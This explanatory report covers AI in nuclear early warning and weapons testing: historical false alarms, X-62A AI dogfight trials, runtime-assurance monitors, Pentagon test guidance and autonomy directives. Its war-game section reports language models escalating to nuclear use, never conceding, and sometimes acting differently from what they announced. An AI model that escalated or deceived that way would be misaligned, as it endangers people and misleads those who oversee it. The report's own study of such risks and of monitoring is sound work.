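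A small computer at NORAD turned warning data into messages for the other command posts. It sent these messages constantly to check the lines, with zeros in place of the missile count. A faulty component randomly replaced some zeros with 2s. NORAD's own screen received its data by another route and never showed a missile.

In *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) list three clues that exposed the error within minutes. The sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no pattern that a real attack would produce, and the displays differed between command posts. Even so, the conference did not end until 32 minutes after the first display, and an airborne command post in the Pacific took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no threat.

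The fault returned on 6 June while NORAD was running the same equipment to find it. A program installed to catch a repeat failed to detect it, and the bomber crews started their engines again. Investigators blamed a 46-cent chip, although Brown later told Carter that NORAD could not make the chip fail again in tests.

### The Soviet alarm of September 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a computer at the command centre for Soviet early-warning satellites signalled an American missile launch. Within minutes it had signalled five. The crew checked the equipment and software and found no fault, but the picture they could see from the satellites' sensors did not confirm a launch. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, reported the alarm as false, partly because he did not believe the United States would start a war with so few missiles.

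*False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) inferred that high clouds above a missile base in Montana had reflected sunlight directly into a satellite's infrared sensor. This is consistent with the official inquiry, which reportedly found that the software had mishandled the signal in difficult lighting. The Soviet Union later added a satellite with a different view of the American missile fields, so that at least one satellite would always be free of such reflections.

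Petrov's visual check was weaker than the American check against radar because the picture came from the same satellites as the alarm. Soviet radars would have provided independent evidence, but they could detect missiles only about 15 minutes before impact, when half the warning time had gone.

Forden and his co-authors called the incident "all but disastrous", but one of them, Podvig, has since become less alarmed. His *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (2025) relies on memoirs and interviews, because almost no Soviet documents are available. He concludes that the alarm probably reached the General Staff automatically and that others would probably have recognised it as false without Petrov. He finds no evidence that anyone on the General Staff considered acting on it. Soviet commanders normally planned to wait for nuclear explosions on their own territory before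 ordering a launch. At most, they would have sent a preliminary command that made it possible to transmit a launch order. Podvig's later view is more convincing because it takes account of these procedures, but it assumes that frightened people would have followed them.

### Two sensors and one shared fault

The American missile warning system combines satellites that detect the heat of a rocket motor with radars that detect the missile itself. Sunlight on a cloud may trigger a false alarm from the satellites, but the radars should not detect a missile.

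If each of two types of sensor falsely signals an attack in one hour out of 1,000, each will do so about nine times a year. If their errors are independent, the probability that both do so in the same hour is 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million, which is about once in 114 years.

Now let both feed a computer that invents an attack on both channels in one hour out of 10,000. Then:

chance of a double false alarm ≈ shared fault + (first sensor × second sensor) = 0.0001 + 0.000001

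The double alarm now occurs about once every 14 months. Making one of the sensors ten times more accurate would reduce its frequency by less than 1 per cent, because the computer causes nearly all of these alarms. A learned model that merged satellite and radar data could create this problem even if it analysed each source better than the old software did.

In June 1980 the shared fault lay between the sensors and the screens, so officers could bypass it by looking at the sensors' own readings. Its output was also obviously random. A faulty learned model might produce a plausible attack, with sensible numbers and flight paths, and send the same picture to every command post. Officers would then lack two of the three clues they had in 1980, the random output and the differences between command posts.

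Requiring two sensors to agree also increases the chance of missing a real attack. If each sensor independently detects 99 per cent of real attacks, both will detect only about 98 per cent of them.

### A failure rate that nobody can measure

NORAD had plenty of data on false alarms but less complete records of computer errors. Hart and Goldwater counted 147 conferences about possible threats to North America in the 18 months to June 1980, about one every four days. Only four led to the next level of conference, and none involved an attack. NORAD's spokesmen guessed that its equipment sent out false data two or three times a year, but nobody had recorded these errors before June 1980.

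There is no corresponding record of real attacks. Engineers can measure whether a satellite detects foreign missile tests, but they cannot measure how often the whole system, including the president, would respond correctly to a mass attack. They have to use simulations, which contain only the attacks their designers imagined. Testing the live equipment is dangerous, as the alarms of November 1979 and 6 June 1980 showed. NORAD then spent $16 million on a separate test centre, according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO.

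The absence of an accidental nuclear war is also weak evidence that the risk is low. If the risk were 1 per cent a year, there would still be a 45 per cent chance of avoiding one for 80 years. Soviet designers aimed to make an unauthorised launch about as unlikely as a catastrophic collision with a large asteroid. They could design for that goal, but no feasible number of trials could confirm that they had met it. They also could not rely on improving the system by learning from its failures, because the first failure would end the programme.

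### Five places where AI could be used

The consequences of an error depend on how much time and independent evidence remain after it. In order of increasing danger:

| Possible use of AI | Example of an error | What could still stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Maintenance | The software misses a failing chip | Spare equipment and comparison of displays |
| Planning in peacetime | A war plan rests on a wrong assumption about the enemy | Months of review |
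| Sensor analysis | The software labels reflected sunlight as a launch | A different kind of sensor |
| Warning assessment and crisis advice | Leaders hear that an attack has begun | A few minutes of questioning |
| Launch | Missiles leave because of a false alarm | Nothing, since nobody can recall them |

Planning moves up the list if leaders ask for new options during a crisis, because the months of review are gone.

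The Soviet Union came closest to automating the launch order. Its Perimeter system could send launch orders to missile silos by rocket if normal communications failed. Documents from the 1980s discuss a mode in which the system would issue the order automatically after detecting nuclear explosions and the loss of the leadership. Podvig reports that the idea did not have enough support among Soviet leaders and that the system never operated in that mode, so a person would still have had to assess the situation.

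An error in the third row can be reported to a president as fact. For example, a model might give each of five flashes a 60 per cent chance of being a launch. If a second program treats the flashes as independent, it will calculate a 99 per cent chance that at least one is real. But if all five flashes have the same cause, which might be a bank of cloud, the chance of a false alarm is still 40 per cent. A language model might then summarise the result as "five missiles launched" and add a time of impact. An adviser who read only that summary would have no reason to ask whether cloud had caused the flashes.

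People can strip out uncertainty in the same way. In a memoir that the National Security Archive quotes, former defence secretary Robert Gates recounted one of the alarms as Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, had described it to him. An aide woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to say that 250 missiles were coming, then called again to say 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute away from calling Carter when he learned in a third call that other warning systems showed no launches. The archive dates this to November 1979 and Kimball to 3 June 1980. The June alarm began at 2.26 a.m., which better fits a call at three. On either date, Brzezinski heard a number over the telephone while officers elsewhere could see that the sensors had detected nothing.

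### Whether automation could make warning safer

Some automation would probably reduce false alarms. A program can compare every outgoing message with the sensor data behind it, and fatigue doesn't affect it. NORAD added such a check after June 1980, along with a display of what it was sending to the other command posts. A model trained on decades of reflections, satellite debris and missile tests might also have rejected the signal that Petrov saw. Fewer false alarms would make officers less likely to ignore a real one, which was one of Brown's worries in 1980.

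One objection is that such a model would do best on the kinds of false alarm that engineers already know about. GAO said of unusual missile flight paths that "no system can be built to cover all exceptions", and a learned system would have the same problem with inputs unlike its training data. Better performance could also remove a safeguard. Soviet officers were sceptical of alarms partly because their equipment was unreliable. When a malfunction in the mid-1970s sent about 30 missile command centres an order to go on combat alert, only one obeyed. Officers who had watched a system work perfectly for ten years might be much more likely to obey.

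Governments might also stop planning to wait for confirmation of an attack if their leaders came to believe that AI had made warning systems good enough. In 1979 William Odom, the White House aide who forwarded Brown's memo, opposed launching missiles quickly on an electronic warning because the systems were "just not good enough", according to the National Security Archive. Since 2020, Russia's published doctrine has allowed nuclear use on "reliable data" that ballistic missiles are on their way, although Podvig doubts that this is Russia's preferred option.

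Software that can only cast doubt on an alarm is therefore easier to justify than software that can confirm one. It could still delay the response to a real attack, but a country whose weapons can survive a first strike can accept some delay. One Soviet document assumed that only about 15 per cent of mobile launchers would survive and that the survivors could still destroy 80 targets in the United States.

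### Language models in nuclear war games

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) tested five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, in three invented scenarios: a neutral one, an invasion and a cyberattack. In each simulation, one model played all eight nations, choosing from 27 actions, from trade talks to nuclear attack, over 14 turns. All five models showed some escalation that was hard to predict, and in rare cases a nation used nuclear weapons. These models are long out of date, but the study set the pattern for later experiments.

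In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran 21 games between two nuclear powers, totaling 329 turns. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash each played six games against each rival and one against a copy of itself. On every turn, each side announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announced intention. The simulation sometimes randomly replaced an action with a more aggressive one to represent an accident.

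Both sides made nuclear signals in 95 per cent of the games, a figure that includes alerts and posturing as well as attacks. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86 per cent of its games, Gemini in 79 per cent and GPT-5.2 in 64 per cent. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and the accident rule caused the other two by escalating GPT-5.2's moves, which were already extreme. No model chose any of the eight options for conceding or surrendering.

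Deadlines seemed to make nuclear use much more likely. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its open-ended games and in all of its games with a time limit. However, only certain scenarios had deadlines, so Payne could not fully separate the effect of the deadlines from the effect of the stories.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, again including GPT-5.2, with single multiple-choice questions on nuclear policy instead of games. The models gave about 380,000 answers. In crisis scenarios, every model chose nuclear use in less than 2 per cent of answers and nuclear threats in 8 to 22 per cent. When asked the same question five times, the models gave the same answer every time for only 43 per cent of crisis prompts. For 24 per cent, their answers included both nuclear and non-nuclear choices.

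Part of the gap between the two studies comes from how they count nuclear use. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns, and a 2 per cent chance of nuclear use on each turn would add up to a 28 per cent chance per game. The rest is probably because the models in Payne's games faced an escalating opponent and were trying to win.

These experiments can show that a behaviour is possible and that a deadline or a repeated question may change it, which is enough to reject a claim that a model is always cautious. They cannot measure how often a model would give a president dangerous advice. Payne's models played leaders rather than advising them, and the instructions described one of those leaders as unpredictable, so some of the bravado may have been role-play. Neither Payne nor Jensen and colleagues had people play the same scenarios for comparison. To test advice, researchers would give experienced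 officials the same crisis with and without a model's help and record whether their decisions changed.

### What governments have promised

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Jensen and colleagues list the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France, India and Pakistan, but not Israel or North Korea. In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping jointly affirmed the need for human control over the decision. Their statement was political and did not provide for inspections or penalties. Both countries were still on the list in August 2026, after Biden had left office.

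American law goes a little further. A 2023 bill to require human oversight, which Rivera and colleagues mention, lapsed. But the defence authorisation act for 2025 made it US policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring people to take positive action to carry out a president's nuclear decision. The act does not ban the use of AI in warning or planning.

The pledges cover the last row of the table but mostly do not cover the fourth. A president who had six minutes to decide and saw only a program's conclusion would still make the decision, as the pledges require, but could not judge whether the program was right. A promise that warning officers will always have direct access to data from at least two kinds of sensor would cover that case. Governments could make this promise without revealing how their sensors work.

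## Testing learned systems: the X-62A aircraft and the 2025 test guide

Unlike a real nuclear attack, a fighter manoeuvre can be rehearsed many times, and the test pilot can land when something looks wrong. The US Air Force has therefore been able to use fighter aircraft to test learned software in a dangerous job. Much of this work took place on the X-62A VISTA, a two-seat F-16 that engineers rebuilt so that software can fly it and make it handle like other aircraft.

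### Twenty-one flights

The X-62A's learned controllers, or agents, first taught themselves to dogfight over "billions" of simulated runs that rewarded good moves, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*. They consistently beat human pilots in simulation. But a learned controller gets better at whatever its score rewards, and the simulations did not penalise turns that would have broken the aircraft. Engineers had to add structural limits before the live flights.

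The agents first flew the real aircraft between 1 and 16 December 2022. They made 12 flights for two programmes, according to AFRL, the Air Force's research laboratory. One programme's agents fought a simulated enemy beyond visual range, while agents from Air Combat Evolution (ACE), a programme of the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, fought computer-generated opponents at close range. ACE had made 21 test flights by September 2023, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests* (2024). The team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software during this testing (Kohler, 2024, *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*).

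That September the X-62A flew against F-16s with human pilots. It began with defensive manoeuvres, then flew offensive ones, and finally made nose-to-nose passes within 2,000 feet at 1,200 miles an hour. If that was the jets' combined closing speed, they would have covered 2,000 feet in 1.1 seconds. Air & Space Forces Magazine gives the speed as Mach 2, but an F-16 can hardly reach that, let alone dogfight at it, so the official figure of 1,200 miles an hour is more plausible.

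The agents had to stay within the aircraft's speed and load limits and avoid the ground and other aircraft. They also had to follow the rules that human pilots follow in combat training, including those on where they may use a weapon and whether the line of fire is clear. DefenseScoop quotes the Pentagon as saying that the team developed new ways to train and test agents to meet these requirements "in advance of formal verification methods", meaning that nobody could yet prove mathematically that an agent would comply.

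Safety pilots aboard the X-62A could disengage the AI with a switch. They never used it during the dogfights, and ACE's manager said they had not taken control in the earlier flights either. He would not say who won because the results are classified. In December 2023, Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, said the AI "wins routinely" in DARPA's work on crewed against uncrewed fighters, given how the researchers had structured the test.

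For safety, the lack of interventions matters more than the score. It is good evidence that a careful team can fly learned agents close to another aircraft without an accident. It is much weaker evidence of how often an agent would fail, because the 21 flights did not all test the same system. The team changed an average of nearly 5,000 lines of code per flight.

Kendall also argued that a person who tries to intervene in such a fight will lose, because a good pilot needs a few tenths of a second to act and the software needs almost no time. The Air Force plans to buy more than a thousand uncrewed jets, called Collaborative Combat Aircraft, which will have no safety pilot. If Kendall is right about speed, someone watching from another aircraft will not be an adequate replacement for one.

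### Later flights

Kendall flew in the X-62A in 2024 while its agents responded to a simulated threat. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025), by an Air Force test pilot, listed what the aircraft's tests still lacked: real-world sensors, contested environments, uncooperative adversaries, and missions other than air combat. An agent in war has to work from whatever its sensors detect, without the exact opponent position that engineers could supply in the earlier fights.

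The Air Force partly closed the first gap in April 2026. In a test programme called HAVE HEAT, the X-62A carried an infrared sensor pod, and an agent used the pod's live data to steer towards a T-38 trainer aircraft. Lockheed Martin (2026), which makes the pod, reports 27 AI-controlled intercepts in eight flights. Kohler, in *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*, reports that in a parallel programme the Air Force put another company's agent on the aircraft and tested stricter safety rules for keeping an autonomous aircraft within limits its users set. The X-62A is due to receive a radar next. Army Recognition reports that Lockheed Martin and the Air Force have also flown an agent that manoeuvres to evade missiles.

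In July, DARPA (2026) announced that an agent was also flying a standard F-16 fitted with a conversion kit, again with a pilot on board who could take over with a switch. DARPA plans to use jets converted this way to test several agents together in combat beyond visual range. DARPA's programme manager, James Valpiani, who had run the test pilot school during the dogfights, said that "many hard questions remain concerning the performance and trustworthiness of combat AI".

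### Runtime assurance

An aircraft without pilots needs some other way to stop a bad command. Runtime assurance is a simple, verified monitor that overrides a complex controller before it breaks a safety limit. It has four parts:

1. The complex controller, which may be a neural network or a person, proposes a command, such as a steep dive.
2. The monitor predicts what would happen if the aircraft gave up that plan now and escaped.
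3. The backup controller can fly the escape. It does one thing, such as levelling off, and is simple enough for engineers to analyse fully.
4. The switching rule determines whose command reaches the aircraft's controls.

Engineers then have to prove that the backup works and that the monitor always switches to it in time, but they do not have to prove anything about the neural network.

The monitor has to look ahead because an aircraft can be above its minimum height but already unable to stay above it. Suppose a jet is diving at 500 feet a second, and the backup needs three seconds to reduce the descent rate steadily to zero. The jet loses another 750 feet in that time, so if the minimum height is 18,700 feet, the backup has to start by 19,450 feet.

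Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, describe a version that they flew on the X-62A in September 2024. Older systems switch completely from the pilot to the backup, which can be abrupt. This one blends the two:

command sent = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup's command

λ = e^(−β × margin)

The margin is the smallest distance from any limit during the predicted escape, which must also end in a safe state. The parameter β sets how early the backup starts to take over. With β at 0.01 per foot (a value chosen here for illustration), the backup has 5 per cent of the control at a margin of 300 feet, 37 per cent at 100 feet and all of it at zero. The backup manoeuvre was a 180-degree turn at constant height, which takes the aircraft away from a boundary.

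A human pilot stood in for the complex controller and tried to break the limits. Over five flights and 14 test points, the system kept the jet between 18,700 and 22,700 feet and on the permitted side of an invisible boundary, even when the pilot banked hard towards it. However, the jet exceeded its acceleration limit of 4 g, or four times the force of gravity, by fractions of a g. The engineers had capped only the commanded acceleration, and the real controls responded in a more complicated way than their model did. A lower cap would solve this problem.

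Singletary and colleagues still count all 14 test points as successes. They attribute the overshoot to the simplified model behind their mathematical guarantee, which treats the aircraft as a single point flying without wind. A system can only ever be verified for some model of the world. The tests also showed a drawback of caution. The backup began to act well before the jet reached the floor, and when the pilot kept pushing down, the jet bobbed up and down.

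These flights tested the monitor with a human pilot, not an AI agent. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) had earlier tested it in a simulation of the X-62A with a neural network that had learned by trial and error. The monitor works the same way in both cases, since it uses only the proposed command and the aircraft's state. A hostile pilot is in some ways a good test because he deliberately looks for the limits, but a network can issue commands many times a second, in sequences no pilot would think of.

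### A height limit and a lawful target

Height is a nearly ideal quantity to monitor. An altimeter measures it independently of the learned controller, and the limit is a single number. The monitor can use physics to predict fairly well where the aircraft will be in ten seconds, and levelling off is nearly always a safe response.

The condition "this is a lawful target" has none of these advantages, and no instrument measures it. A truck's status depends on whose it is and how it is being used. Attacking a truck that is clearly military can still be unlawful if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. A soldier who surrenders stops being a lawful target within seconds, though he looks much the same to a camera. A monitor that checked all this would have to recognise objects and judge intentions. It would be at least as complex as the recogniser it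 checked, so nobody could verify it either. If both were trained on the same photographs, they would probably make the same mistakes.

The backup action can also be unsafe. Holding fire is safe when the possible target is a parked truck, but not when it is a missile 40 seconds from a ship. A drone that has already begun its dive can safely turn away only if it has somewhere harmless to go.

Engineers can monitor substitutes for lawfulness, such as the edges of the permitted area, the hours of an operation, a list of protected coordinates, or whether an aircraft has answered an identification signal. These limits are worth having because they stop gross errors whatever the network does. But they depend on people having drawn the area and compiled the list correctly. The school in Minab lay inside a compound that planners had chosen to attack, and a monitor enforcing their plan would have let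 the missiles through.

The X-62A's rules show the same division. The Pentagon listed weapons engagement zones and clear avenues of fire among its "ethical requirements" for the agents. Both are mostly matters of geometry, so testers could measure whether an agent complied. Testers did not have to check whether an agent could choose a lawful opponent, because the F-16 it was supposed to fight was known in advance.

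### The Pentagon's guidebook

In September 2025 the Department of Defense published the *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook*, which gives advice on testing machines of this kind. Developmental testing takes place while engineers are still building a system and can correct it. Operational testing is done later to see whether ordinary troops can use the system in realistic conditions.

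The guidebook covers systems that act physically and independently, whether they run on learned models or on complex written rules. It excludes "human decision aids that do not physically act". The launcher recogniser is therefore covered when it steers a drone but not when it draws boxes on an analyst's screen. A program that ranks targets for approval is also excluded. Decision aids may still have guidance, because the Pentagon has a separate guidebook for AI-enabled systems. But the boundary depends on a system's formal role, as the software categories in MIL-STD-882E do, and that role is misleading when a person approves every recommendation.

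Testing starts with the conditions of use. The Department of Defense wants testers involved when officials write the requirements, so that each requirement is measurable and the assumed conditions are recorded. It lists weather, terrain, traffic, bystanders, enemy actions and the behaviour of friendly units as conditions that can vary. These can combine in billions or trillions of ways. Ten factors with ten possible values each give 10 billion combinations, and simulating one per second would take about 317 years. Testers therefore have to choose a sample, and statistical methods help them spread it across the whole range instead of repeating the easy cases.

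Most of the sample has to come from simulation. The guidebook describes a mixture of live tests, which use real equipment outdoors; virtual tests, which put people into a simulated setting; and constructive tests, in which software represents everything. Programmes should begin mostly with constructive tests and add the others as the system matures. They can also fly the software on substitute aircraft, moving from small drones to a jet such as the X-62A and then to the intended aircraft. Pentagon rules require officials to accredit each simulation for a specific purpose, because a simulator that models flight accurately may be useless for judging how a truck in dust appears on camera.

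Adversarial tests use simulated enemies, including AI ones, to look for weaknesses in a system. They are essential for weapons, though they depend on the testers' guesses about the enemy. The Department of Defense acknowledges this limit and recommends repeating the tests as testers learn more about the system.

Continuous testing replaces a few large test events with checks throughout development and use. A single team tests each change, automatically where possible, and passes the results directly to the engineers. AFRL's team worked much like this on the X-62A, where it could update agents with data from one flight and fly them again within hours. The guidebook also says that complete testing before deployment is often impossible and that many of the worst failures are very rare. It therefore advises forces to keep monitoring a system after accepting it and to have specialist teams test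 it by attacking it.

The guidebook's last stage, the analysis of results, includes task-based certification, in which testers certify a system for particular tasks instead of declaring it safe in general, much as an instructor signs off a trainee pilot for one manoeuvre at a time. The launcher recogniser might be certified to count trucks on desert roads in daylight but not to choose what to attack. Certification protects people only if the force keeps to the certified tasks. Soldiers have often used equipment for jobs its designers never intended, and the guidebook warns that an aircraft built to navigate by satellite in a small conflict may end up in a large one where the enemy jams the signal.

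### What CNAS wanted changed

Six months earlier, the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, had published recommendations on the same subject in *Safe and Effective* (2025). The report and the guidebook recommend much of the same method. Both call for involving testers early, updating metrics as the mission changes, and sharing simulation tools so that each programme does not build its own.

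They differ on which systems should get special attention. CNAS would identify them by the features that make them hard to test, rather than by a broad definition of AI or autonomy or a supplier's description of its product. A program that ranks targets could qualify if nobody can explain its output, even though it doesn't physically move anything. This approach is better for targeting, where software can do great harm by influencing people's decisions.

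CNAS also wants contracts to require suppliers to share how they built a system and which parts use AI. Otherwise testers may encounter "hidden AI" and test it with methods meant for ordinary code. The guidebook calls for open designs and for instruments that record a system's internal decisions, but a test team cannot demand information that the contract does not require the supplier to share. CNAS also recommends turning principles such as equitability into numerical measures that testers can assess.

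The 2025 test guide's most debatable proposal is to adapt the safety rules for tests, since a failed uncrewed flight risks mostly money. That reasoning is sensible over an empty range, but it did not apply to the X-62A's dogfights, which had people in both aircraft. An uncrewed weapon with a live warhead can also endanger anyone within its reach.

### How many clean trials are enough

Suppose a system fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of n trials in a row without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below p, testers need so many clean trials that a system failing at rate p would get through them only 5 per cent of the time:

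(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. The last column below shows how many flights this would take at the pace of April 2026, when the X-62A made 27 intercepts in eight flights.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials needed | Flights at the April pace |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 | 9 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 89 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 888 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 8,876 |

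For small rates, n is roughly 3 divided by p, so showing a failure rate ten times lower takes ten times as many trials. If every attempt succeeded and the conditions varied enough to count as separate trials, the 27 intercepts rule out only a failure rate above about 10.5 per cent. The test was only meant to find out whether the idea worked at all.

The test is also hard to pass. A system that fails on average once in 200 trials has half the failure rate allowed by a limit of one in 100, yet it has only a 22 per cent chance of completing 299 trials without a failure. If testers allow one failure, they need 473 trials to support the same claim. They may be tempted to make a small change after each failure and start again. But if the changes achieve nothing and the true failure rate stays at 1 per cent, the chance of at least one clean run in five attempts is more than one in five. Testers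 who reported only the clean run would overstate their confidence by giving it as 95 per cent.

A computer can run 29,956 simulated trials overnight to measure how often the system fails in the simulator. The AFRL team thought it critical to fly its agents in the real aircraft to find out how the simulator and the aircraft differed.

### When the result expires

Completing 299 trials without a failure is evidence about one version of a system in one range of conditions. If engineers retrain the model, they must rerun the old tests on the new version, which is quick with recorded images but slow with aircraft. Developers who keep adjusting a model until it passes tests on the same images gradually fit it to those images, so they also need new ones.

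A change in conditions can make a system unreliable even if its software stays the same. In December 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior Air Force intelligence officer, described an experimental target recogniser that had failed in this way, Defense One reported. Its developers had trained it on images of a single missile seen at a slant, then gave it data from another sensor that looked almost straight down at several missiles. It was right about 25 per cent of the time but reported 90 per cent confidence. Simpson attributed the failure to the training data rather than the algorithm.

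The recogniser is old and is a poor guide to what current models can do. But the mistake is still easy to make, because nothing in the model's output revealed it. The same network produces both the answer and the confidence score, so both can be wrong when it processes a view it wasn't trained on. This makes the score a poor monitor, since it lacks the independence of an altimeter, which keeps working when the pilot is confused.

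The formula assumes that trials and later uses come from the same mixture of cases, but an enemy changes that mixture on purpose. Suppose a recogniser always fails when a truck carries a certain pattern of netting, and one truck in 10,000 carries it. A test on 2,995 random trucks would miss the flaw about three times in four. If the enemy discovers the flaw and puts the netting on all its trucks, the failure rate rises from 0.01 per cent to 100 per cent without any change in the software.

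The Pentagon's AI office has accepted that approval cannot be permanent. In *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*, Kapusta, Jin and colleagues (2025) call it essential to revalidate systems periodically or after particular events. In their framework, declaring a system assured depends on the work of keeping it assured. For the launcher recogniser, the events could include a new camera, a retrained model, a move to another region and the first sign of a new decoy.

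### An assurance case for the launcher recogniser

An assurance case is a structured argument of the kind Richard and colleagues applied to AI agents. Its writers must set down why a test result should hold in the field. In Kapusta and colleagues' scheme, the top claim is always that the system, within its defined scope, will achieve its intended outcomes without unacceptable risk throughout its life.

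For the recogniser, a more specific claim might be: "By day, over the desert roads of this district, at least nine in ten of the vehicles it flags are launchers." Suppose, as before, that 100 launchers are among 100,000 vehicles and that it finds them all. It can then afford 11 false flags among 99,900 other vehicles, a rate of about one in 9,000. By the formula, testers would need roughly 27,000 civilian vehicles without a single false flag. With photographs this is a feasible number. The argument could then run as follows:

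| Step in the argument | Evidence | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The test vehicles resemble those on the roads | Recent traffic surveys, pictures from the same camera | New camouflage, or refugees fleeing in trucks |
| The recogniser almost never flags a civilian vehicle | 27,000 clean results | Thousands of the pictures show the same few trucks |
| It works only in the conditions tested | Trials of a monitor that uses a clock, a map and an altimeter | Dust or fog during the permitted hours |
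| The drone carries the version that passed | A check of the file before each flight | An update after the check |

Engineers can do a lot to strengthen the last three steps by photographing more trucks, adding a visibility sensor and locking the file. The first step is the weakest because it is partly a prediction about what people will do, and those people want it to be wrong. Clean results from last month's traffic cannot prove it, however many there are, and the 2021 recogniser would have failed at this step.

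The claim also depends on how many launchers there are. If the enemy withdraws nine out of ten launchers, the same recogniser will flag 10 launchers and 11 other vehicles, so more than half of its flags will be wrong even though its error rate is unchanged. The case would need a rule for suspending the claim when launchers become scarce. Even a perfect case of this kind would establish only that a vehicle is a launcher, and someone would still have to determine whose it is and who is near it.

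Writing all this out takes time, and the Department of Defense concedes that it is difficult to assign an overall level of confidence to a complex case. The main benefit is that specialists have to look at each other's work. Kapusta and colleagues describe how a security team may test a robot's software for familiar weaknesses while a safety board approves its mechanical parts, and neither checks whether a doctored image could make the robot move dangerously. When both kinds of work belong to a single argument, someone has to address that question or leave a visible gap.

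### Cuts to the operational test office

A programme seeking approval usually writes its own assurance case, so someone without a stake in the result has to review it. For major American weapons, the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), which Congress created in 1983, does much of this work. It oversees the services' operational tests and reports to both the defense secretary and Congress.

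In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to shrink from 94 people to 46, made up of 30 civilians, 15 members of the armed forces and one senior leader. He wrote in a memo that a review had found redundant and non-essential functions that went beyond what the law required and slowed the delivery of weapons. The Pentagon expected to save more than $300 million a year. Senator Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, warned that such a small staff might be unable to oversee critical programmes properly.

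Hegseth had a point that a second review takes time and duplicates work by each service's own operational testers, but those testers work for the service that wants the weapon. The staff cut also came as learned systems were adding to the work, because each retrained model can need a new round of tests. A smaller staff must still run the same number of failure-free trials to support a reliability claim.

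The office's formal duties did not shrink in proportion to the cut. The guidebook, published four months later, reproduces the directive on autonomous weapons, which still gives DOT&E duties after a weapon's first operational tests. The office is to direct the collection of data from the weapon in use, and further tests whenever an update changes how the weapon operates. In June 2026 President Donald Trump ordered the Pentagon to update that directive, so these duties may change.

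## Approval rules and human control: the US directive, the UK rules and the UN talks

The directive that Trump told the Pentagon to update is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09. It determines which weapons senior officials must approve before the military can develop or use them. The main test is whether a weapon can choose its own targets, regardless of how many people a mistake could kill. A small drone that hunts for launchers by itself therefore needs six approvals from four officials, while a program that proposes a thousand targets for officers to approve needs none.

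### What counts as an autonomous weapon

Autonomous weapon systems choose and engage targets by themselves once activated. They include operator-supervised systems, whose operators can end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". A semi-autonomous system should engage only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected.

A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific group, but a model of tank does not. An officer who sends a missile against the six tanks beside a certain bridge has selected the target. If the officer sends it against any tank of a given model in the valley, the missile selects the target, which makes it autonomous.

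A semi-autonomous weapon may find, track and identify possible targets, point them out, time the shot and steer towards the target, as long as the operator keeps control over what to attack. The SMASH rifle sight fits this description. The definition also depends on what the designers intended. If a homing drone loses track of its target truck behind some trees and locks on to the van behind it, the directive treats this as a failure and still classes the weapon as semi-autonomous.

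None of these definitions mentions machine learning. Patriot in automatic mode runs on written rules, but the directive treats it as autonomous, just as it would a weapon that a neural network fires by itself. The directive does not cover cyber tools, unarmed vehicles, mines, unguided munitions or anything that is not a weapon system.

### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

Every weapon the directive covers, including semi-autonomous ones, must allow commanders and operators to apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. The Department of Defense does not define "appropriate" or require a person to approve each attack. Reviewers consider how people will plan the weapon's use as well as how they will operate it, so a commander can apparently meet the standard before launch by choosing the area, time and type of target.

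The standard is flexible because an officer who studies the traffic on a road for a week before releasing a drone over it may exercise more judgment than one who approves a target every 20 seconds. But the wording gives reviewers no way to measure judgment in either case, which makes the standard hard to fail. The wording could also affect OpenAI's contract, which stops its models from independently directing weapons only where law, regulation or policy requires "human control". A rule requiring appropriate judgment may not count as one requiring human control.

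The directive also requires the display to make clear which actions the operator must take and which the system will take, and to give feedback on the system's status. The Gettysburg's crew lacked that feedback and did not know that their identification system had failed. A weapon must finish its engagements within the time and area its commander intended. If it cannot, it must stop or request the operator's input.

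The Department of Defense requires realistic tests against enemies who adapt, and further tests whenever a change might weaken a critical safety feature. Before a weapon is fielded, testers must also show that engineers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. The directive calls for programmes to reduce unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still meeting mission objectives, but it sets no maximum failure rate. It makes the under secretary for research and engineering responsible for overseeing work on minimum thresholds, which determine much of the cost of testing.

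### The senior review, its exemptions and the waiver

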